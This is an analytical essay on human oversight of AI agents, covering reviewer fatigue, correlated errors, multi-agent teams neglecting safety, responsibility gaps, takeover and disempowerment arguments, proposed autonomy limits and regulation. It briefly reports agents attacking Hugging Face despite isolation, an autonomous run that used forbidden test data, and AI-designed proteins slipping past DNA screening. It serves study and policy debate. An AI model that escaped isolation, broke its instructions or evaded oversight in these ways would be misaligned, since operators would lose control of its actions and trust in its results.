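A principal can try to make up for incomplete instructions by reviewing the results. Review fails when the output is too unfamiliar for people to know what to look for, or when it arrives faster than they can read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the second problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets past review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve so many requests that they stop noticing what they are approving. People also show *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

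*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't apply directly to practice. Still, even the very experienced radiologists often followed a wrong suggestion when they could probably have rated the mammogram correctly alone.

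In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review an agent's work. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the checks, even though the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

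Skilled programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. That comparison involves few people and tasks of unequal difficulty, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

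*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

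The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality and cannot rule this out. Reading less of the code can also be reasonable. If a review takes ten minutes and one change in 1,000 contains a serious fault, reviewers spend about 167 hours for each fault they could find, and many faults take less time than that to repair later. But this calculation requires knowing how common the faults are and how much work they would cause, and a principal who has delegated an open-ended choice usually knows neither.

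A second doubt concerns the experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most studies of oversight for using artificial tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. An analysis of the notes could barely identify which doctors had received the chatbot's help. This is good evidence that doctors don't always defer to a machine, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

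*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI could choose whether to consult a language model, and some of them received faulty advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports, apparently from this trial, that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower among doctors who received the faulty advice.

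In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer. People reviewing an open-ended choice may have no right answer to compare it with and no failed check to alert them, so they will probably do worse than the programmers did.

### Many copies of one mistake

A model's mistake can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a single reviewer's mistake usually affects one piece of work. Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject 10% of good loan applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and the same data, the chance is one in ten. Each bank is as accurate as before, but a good applicant rejected by one bank is now rejected by all ten.

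*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution yet leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls the resulting errors "perfectly correlated".

Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from rival companies also proposed similar hypotheses after reading the same paper, which suggests that the problem extends to open-ended work.

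Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that agreement can look excessive merely because some questions are harder than others. If two models are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If two models each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, but they now agree on 76% of the questions, entirely because the questions differ in difficulty.

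Models can make the same mistake because they share a flaw or because the case is hard, which is a good reason to distrust simple measures of how alike two models are. A loan applicant rejected by ten models fares the same either way. The cause does affect the remedy, because independent human judges would probably struggle with the hard cases too. When banks share a model instead of relying on their own loan officers, the developer can correct every copy once somebody finds a mistake. This is less useful for open-ended choices, where mistakes are hard to find.

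### Teams that leave safety to someone else

People in a group sometimes ignore an emergency that each of them would have dealt with alone, because each expects someone else to act. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave similarly.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it made no unnecessary treatments, the average cost in dollars would be

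$$\frac{27\times 4000+73\times 500}{100}=1445$$

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to favour. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same Claude model.

The teams tended to save money but miss patients who had sepsis. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or on a single team task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

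Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. The coders mostly kept to the parts they were given. The table shows the average safety gain from replacing the ordinary team with another arrangement, and how much of that gain these three behaviours explain.

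| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | +15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | +32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious about its own part. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The gain from the group chat was too uncertain to count as a clear improvement.

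Because the two goals conflict, a team that saves money has not simply made an error. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, but someone who cared more about costs could disagree. That defence of the team is weak for the sepsis task, where a missed case was described as fatal, but stronger for news recommendations. The explanation for the gap is also less certain for news recommendations, since the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7. All the models were Anthropic's. The ordinary team's coders also could not message one another, so poor organisation may explain some of the gap.

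The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because they cooperated too well.

### Inventing something dangerous

A system can also do its task well and still produce something harmful. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described a demonstration in their 2022 paper *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. A small company's software proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be just as deadly. The researchers did not make any of them.

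Software that avoids harm needs some way to predict it, and the same knowledge can be used to cause harm. But the software made only one of the five choices, the choice of candidates. People deliberately asked for something dangerous and kept control of what happened next. The demonstration is therefore better evidence about misuse than about what an agent would do if it chose its own project.

The chemist Derek Lowe pointed out that anyone who wants to poison people can use known nerve agents and has little need for new ones. A predicted poison may also be harmless, unstable or very hard to make. Making chemicals takes practical knowledge that published papers leave out, and the lack of it hinders a would-be poisoner as much as an honest AI scientist.

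Later work has focused on the step between a design and a physical product. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some of this screening software. They worked with its makers on an update that caught most, but not all, of the designs. Screening works like a verifier, except that it rejects bad candidates instead of selecting good ones. It has the same weakness when candidates are new, because it was built around known dangers.

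Giving an agent an open-ended task adds the possibility of an accident. The agent might find something hazardous while looking for something useful, fail to recognise the hazard, and publish the result because nobody had told it not to. The 2022 demonstration makes the first step plausible but is not evidence for the other two.

### Who answers for the result

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn would leave some harms with nobody to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

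1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can adequately predict and control it.
2. Nobody can adequately predict or control a machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

He thought that society would have to give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

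Many critics reject the first premise. The owner of a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible for choosing to keep it. Similarly, a company that gives an unpredictable agent access to its customers' accounts is responsible for taking that risk. This explains who should pay for the harm, but it is less satisfying as an account of blame, because a company that tested its agent carefully may cause the same harm as one that didn't test it at all.

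Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), replies that besides blaming someone, we can hold them responsible by demanding an explanation and insisting on changes, even when nobody foresaw the harm. Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the only available treatment, leave a person with guilt whatever they choose. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher instead argues that it may sometimes be good to spare people that guilt by letting a machine decide.

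Blame may go to the wrong person more often than to nobody. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A programmer who approved one of the silent faults that Dissanayake and colleagues studied could easily be blamed in this way, even though most people in the same position missed the fault too.

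Responsibility is easier to assign when records show who made each of the five choices, but some agents may outlast any such record. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares agents to space junk: people may launch them and forget them, and later nobody will know who set them up or how to turn them off.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Each of these dangers could cause serious harm without threatening humanity as a whole, a distinction Sienicki and Sienicki insist on. A financial collapse or a regional war leaves many people alive and able to rebuild, so anyone who predicts a permanent catastrophe has to explain why recovery would fail.

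On the first route, a system pursues a goal that people don't want and they cannot correct it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we use a machine we cannot interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. The argument needs five premises:

1. Training gives a very capable system a goal that its developers did not want.
2. Their tests do not reveal this before the system has real power.
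3. The system can pursue its goal better if it prevents people from correcting it.
4. It is capable enough, and has enough access to the world, to succeed against everyone who tries to stop it.
5. The resulting harm is permanent.

The first premise has the most support, from specification gaming and evidence that some training makes models seek reward. The Hugging Face attack supports a mild version of the second, since OpenAI had not expected its agents to behave that way. The third is plausible for some goals, because a system can't achieve much once people shut it down. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power. The fourth and fifth concern systems more powerful than any yet observed.

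The steps of an argument can be less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real figures, and these calculations leave out other ways the conclusion could be true.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a second route that requires neither a sudden takeover nor a single system with a dangerous plan. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they depended on people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests. These effects may reinforce one another,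 for example if companies that employ almost nobody use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them.

This argument has its own premises:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most of the work and decisions on which institutions depend.
2. Competition leads firms and governments to hand over these decisions, even if many of them would prefer not to.
3. Institutions serve people less well as they need them less.
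4. Voting, law and consumer choice become too weak to reverse the change.
5. The loss of influence becomes permanent.

Each step in delegating decisions to AI can look sensible. A bank that keeps human loan officers may lose customers to a cheaper rival that uses AI, so managers at both banks may replace their loan officers even if they regret it. The danger is also hard to test for, because the early stages of this delegation would look much like ordinary economic progress.

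The third premise is the most doubtful. Many governments look after retired and disabled people whose labour they do not need. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Some rulers with oil money have ignored their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone making the argument has to show how all of these would fail.

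### The case that people set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they reject the idea that it will sweep institutions aside. They argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of the transformation more than progress in capabilities will. For example, if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years.

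Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and in it they include many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics. The second treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions, so they would ask how to make drug trials faster and more efficient. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise compares AI with electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species.

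They answer the first route mainly by denying the fourth premise. A system that is brilliant at solving problems would still need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and organisations that move slowly. They also doubt that capability is as general as the premise requires, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. They do not deny that a model may acquire unwanted goals, but they see alignment as one defence among several. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. Resilience is relevant to the fifth premise.

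Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weaker against the second route, which could take decades. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that people set the pace of adoption and still expect people to hand over one decision after another. Kapoor and colleagues can rule out this route only if the fourth premise is false and reformed institutions could notice the loss of influence and reverse it. They give reasons to attempt such reforms, but slow adoption alone does not show that the reforms would succeed.

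Some of the bottlenecks they rely on are people checking machines' work, and these checks can fail without anyone deciding to remove them. Anthropic's employees, for example, already struggle to read everything their agents produce. In Yu and colleagues' study, open-source reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because a queue had formed, but the reviewers also approved more and commented less.

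Software may be a special case, because programmers adopt AI early and can undo most mistakes. Hospitals have regulators, professional rules and patients who can sue, and the doctors in the chatbot trial showed no sign of copying its assessments. Kapoor and colleagues' view seems strongest in settings like hospitals, where somebody outside the organisation can insist on careful review. It is weaker for a company that no outsider holds to account for how carefully it checks its agents' work.

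## How much to delegate and which choices to keep

Even a company that has to answer to outsiders cannot review everything its agents do, because reviewers' time is expensive. It can choose what to review by comparing the cost of checking a decision with the loss the check is likely to prevent.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and a review costs 5 and catches 80% of the errors. If an error costs $L$, reviewing a decision saves on average

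$$0.01\times 0.8\times L=0.008L$$

| Cost of an error | Expected loss per decision without review | Saved by review | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 6.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

Review that costs 5 and saves 0.08 is not worth paying for. It breaks even when an error costs 625, and when an error costs 100,000 it saves far more than it costs. But even with review, the expected loss in that last case is 200 per decision, so the company should delegate the decision only if doing so brings in more than 205, the combined cost of errors and review.

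This calculation works for a bank that knows roughly what a bad loan costs. For open-ended choices, usually nobody knows $L$. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost 10 each and the other one costs 10 million. An average error then costs about 10,010, and a review saves about 80. But a company that looked at its first 300 errors would have a 74% chance of finding only cheap ones, and in that case it would sensibly conclude that review was a waste.

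The calculation also gives only an average, which doesn't show whether errors happen together. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, with independent errors, gets about ten wrong each day. If a single fault makes every decision wrong on one day in 100, the average is the same, but all 1,000 errors happen on that day. At 100,000 each, they would cost 100 million, which could bankrupt the company.

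A shared fault is easy to correct once somebody finds it, but if the reviewer cannot see it, it will get through every time. A second reviewer may not help. If the second catches 80% of what the first missed, the remaining loss in the last row falls from 200 to 40, but it stays at 200 if both overlook the same errors. The 80% is also unlikely to hold, since people tend to check less carefully as approving becomes routine.

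### The case against full autonomy

When nobody can estimate how much harm an error would do, a fixed limit may be safer than a calculated one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, proposes such a limit. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance.

In less autonomous systems, developers decide which functions exist, and the model chooses among them. This lets developers block messages to outsiders, for example, but an agent that writes new functions may find a way around the block. Mitchell and her colleagues compared benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles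 and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

The attack on Hugging Face supports their worry, since OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents and failed. But the ability to write and run code is a poor measure of how much a system decides. AlphaEvolve does both continually, but people choose its problem and how its solutions are scored. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on what "beyond limits" means, and developers may not learn that a limit doesn't hold until an agent crosses it.

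In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) oppose letting AI systems develop their own objectives without "responsible human oversight", because a system might replace the goal people gave it with a harmful one. Such systems are at the third level of a scale from 1990. Systems at the first level achieve objectives that people set, and those at the second also adapt to changes around them. AlphaEvolve is acceptable by this standard. Claude's switch from the Riemann hypothesis to the share of zeros on the critical line looks like a new objective, but people checked the result before Anthropic published it.

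Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on their position, arguing that some of their reasons will never expire. That is hard to accept for reasons based on faults in present models, such as deception and reward hacking, which better training might reduce. They also write that autonomous weapons at the second level are enough to threaten humanity if nobody oversees them. Their case therefore depends more on oversight than on who set the objective, and oversight has all the weaknesses of review.

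Opponents of both bans can object that some work cannot wait for a person. A spacecraft near Mars may need more than 40 minutes to get an answer from Earth. FunSearch tried about a million programs, and a person who spent one minute approving each would have had to work nonstop for almost two years. These are good reasons to let a system act without asking each time, but weaker reasons for full autonomy, because people chose the spacecraft's mission and FunSearch's problem and could stop either one.

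### An AI that predicts and does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build powerful AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other would answer questions with probabilities averaged over all the plausible theories. If two equally good theories disagree about whether a drug is lethal, the system should report a 50% chance that it is, rather than pick one theory and sound certain.

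The system's training would differ from a language model's in two ways. First, the system would treat a sentence in a book as evidence that somebody wrote it, which doesn't necessarily make it true. It could then learn why people lie or seek power without learning to imitate them. Second, its training would never reward it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer.

Scientist AI could still help to choose experiments. It would favour those expected to reduce uncertainty the most, and people would carry them out. If $H(\theta)$ is the uncertainty about which theory $\theta$ is right, measured in bits, an experiment with result $y$ has an expected gain of

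$$H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta\mid y)\big]$$

If four genes are equally likely to be responsible, as in the example of the robot Adam, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An experiment that checks one gene yields 0.81 bits of information on average, and one that separates two genes from the other two yields 1 bit. A system can use the formula to pick the better experiment without any preference about which gene is responsible. The formula doesn't show whether anyone needs the answer, so people would still have to choose the question.

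Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a threshold people had set.

The most serious objection is that users could easily turn a good predictor into an agent. Someone could write a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, and then does it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, but they say technical solutions will not be enough without laws and treaties.

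A different worry is that the predictor might acquire a hidden goal by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under certain assumptions,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor}\le C\times R$$

They group all possible predictors by their performance on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and $C$ to be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences.

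Both expectations are plausible, but the proof depends on them. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not provide a finished method for it. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is already working on such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

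### Certificates for different jobs

Feng and colleagues want developers to choose a level of autonomy for each use of an agent. They would not ban agents or give them all the same limits. For high-stakes expert work, where a mistake could have legal consequences, they suggest that the user stay in charge and call on the agent for help. Someone learning a language may also want to do some of the translating, even if the agent could do it all.

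An outside body would then issue *autonomy certificates*, which other developers and their agents could read to learn how an agent behaves. For instance, a hospital's scheduling agent could check another agent's certificate before giving it a patient's records.

This is more practical than one rule for both calculators and weapons, but a level of autonomy is a crude summary, since an approver may decide only minor details. A certificate that listed the five choices separately would be more useful. It would need renewing whenever the developer changed the model or gave it new tools, since either change could alter what the agent does with the same permissions.

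### Whether competition will decide

All these proposals depend on people being able to keep the choices they want to keep. The essayist Gwern Branwen doubted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), giving two reasons to expect agents to replace systems that only advise. First, a company whose AI acts directly will be faster and cheaper, because an adviser has to wait for a person to act. Second, agents should become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, calculations and experiments learns more than one that takes what it is given.

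The founders of the start-up Mechanize made a stronger version of the economic argument in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025). They argued that AI that fully replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, so full automation is inevitable whatever people prefer.

Bengio answers the point about intelligence by arguing that a system can pick informative experiments without having any goal for what happens in the world. That may be true for choosing among theories, but nobody has yet shown that a predictor of this kind can perform as well as the best agents.

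The economic argument is strong where mistakes do little harm, and weaker elsewhere because companies compete under rules. Autopilots can handle most of a flight, but regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, so no airline can undercut its rivals by removing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom", but argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. This reply is weaker when rivals are in countries with different rules, or when outsiders can't tell whether a person made the decision.

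The positions differ in which of the five choices they would leave with people.

| Position | What people keep |
|---|---|
| No agents that write and run code beyond set limits | Limits on the approach, and the power to override; none of the five choices outright |
| No agents that set their own objectives without oversight | The question, or at least supervision of it |
| Scientist AI | The question and the use of the answer; people also run the experiments |
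| Autonomy certificates | Whatever the certified level leaves to the user |
| Leave it to competition | Only what customers, courts or existing laws make it costly to give up |

### A research system that stops for directions

Competition might also preserve human choices that improve the results. *DiscoveryAgent*, the system that lets a scientist redirect it between hypotheses, is a test of this. The scientist supplies data and a broad brief, and the work then goes in rounds:

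1. The system suggests hypotheses based on what it has found so far.
2. The scientist selects one, edits it or writes another. Before deciding, the scientist can question an *audit agent*, which searches the records of earlier rounds and can rerun an analysis.
3. A director agent tests the hypothesis by giving jobs to other agents, which search the literature or write and run code.
4. The system records the findings, including failures, and returns to the scientist.

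The scientist controls the question, makes the final choice of which hypothesis to test, and decides when to stop. The system chooses most of the approach and contributes important ideas. In the fifth round of a study of immune cells, it proposed that genes that both influence and respond to many others are especially likely to be linked to autoimmune disease. Simpler ideas had failed in earlier rounds, and later analyses supported this one.

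In predicting how mutations affect proteins, the run that an expert steered had a median score of 0.551 for ranking the mutations, where 1 is perfect, and the autonomous run had 0.531. The steered run did better on 134 of 217 datasets. The designers warn that steering may not explain the whole difference, because the runs used different models and budgets. The gain is also small and, judging by chess, it may not last. Teams of a person and a computer once played better than the computer alone, but today's best chess programs gain little from human help.

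The scientists' accounts suggest that human guidance helps more in work with no score to maximise. An economist using the system to study home insurance in Florida had to keep correcting it because it tried to prove causes when the economist wanted a description. A biologist compared the work to supervising a new graduate student. An audit later found that the system had sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which undermined one round's conclusion. An astronomer who steered it through 16 rounds and 190 versions of a model found that leaving it alone between rounds reduced approval fatigue. Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may hold their attention better than asking them to approve every step.

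The audit agents seem to make checking much easier. The designers planted errors in a paper and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 each on average, while the four with only the paper and the code found 0.25. Eight people is a very small sample, and real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. But an audit agent also caught a real problem in the autonomous run, which had downloaded test data despite instructions not to use it. The designers restarted the run from the last good checkpoint with tighter controls.

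The researchers say the system is expensive to run, so they tested it with few scientists and did not measure what each part contributes. They also note that it cannot do laboratory work. Letting scientists reject hypotheses has a drawback that is harder to see, because nobody knows what the rejected ones would have led to. An expert who replaces a strange idea with a sensible one will usually save time, but will occasionally discard the best idea of the project.

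### What European law requires

People will keep some choices only if the law protects them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, at least two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

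A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. This resembles the review calculation, but the harm to be weighed includes harm to health and basic rights as well as the company's own losses.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the power to judge and override an output, but it doesn't require them to examine every output. A bank could meet the design requirements and still employ an overseer who approves nearly everything. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so much of the inventive work in laboratories falls outside it.

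These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

### A wait before the next model

The AI Act's oversight duty covers systems in use, but a model can also affect people by helping to build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

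With the wait, people would still decide whether to put a new model to work on AI research. They would have time to look for unwanted goals before the model could influence the training of another. The wait could also slow progress. If a company needs 180 days to produce each generation and cannot start the next until the wait is over, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations it produces in 540 days from three to two. The delay would be shorter if older models could do much of the work in the meantime.

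David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Others share the suspicion. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf, responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, also objected, though he wants regulation. He does not trust the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

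Sacks has a point about some of the plan, since a rich company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. The wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would apply to the few companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic. It could still protect the leading company if rivals had to wait just as they were catching up. Congress could reduce that risk by having an independent body decide which models count as "much stronger" and when the wait ends.

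The 90-day wait would work if it let testers find faults they would otherwise miss, whatever Amodei's motives. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and more records than they could read, so more time would probably have helped them. It would help less with faults that no existing test can detect.
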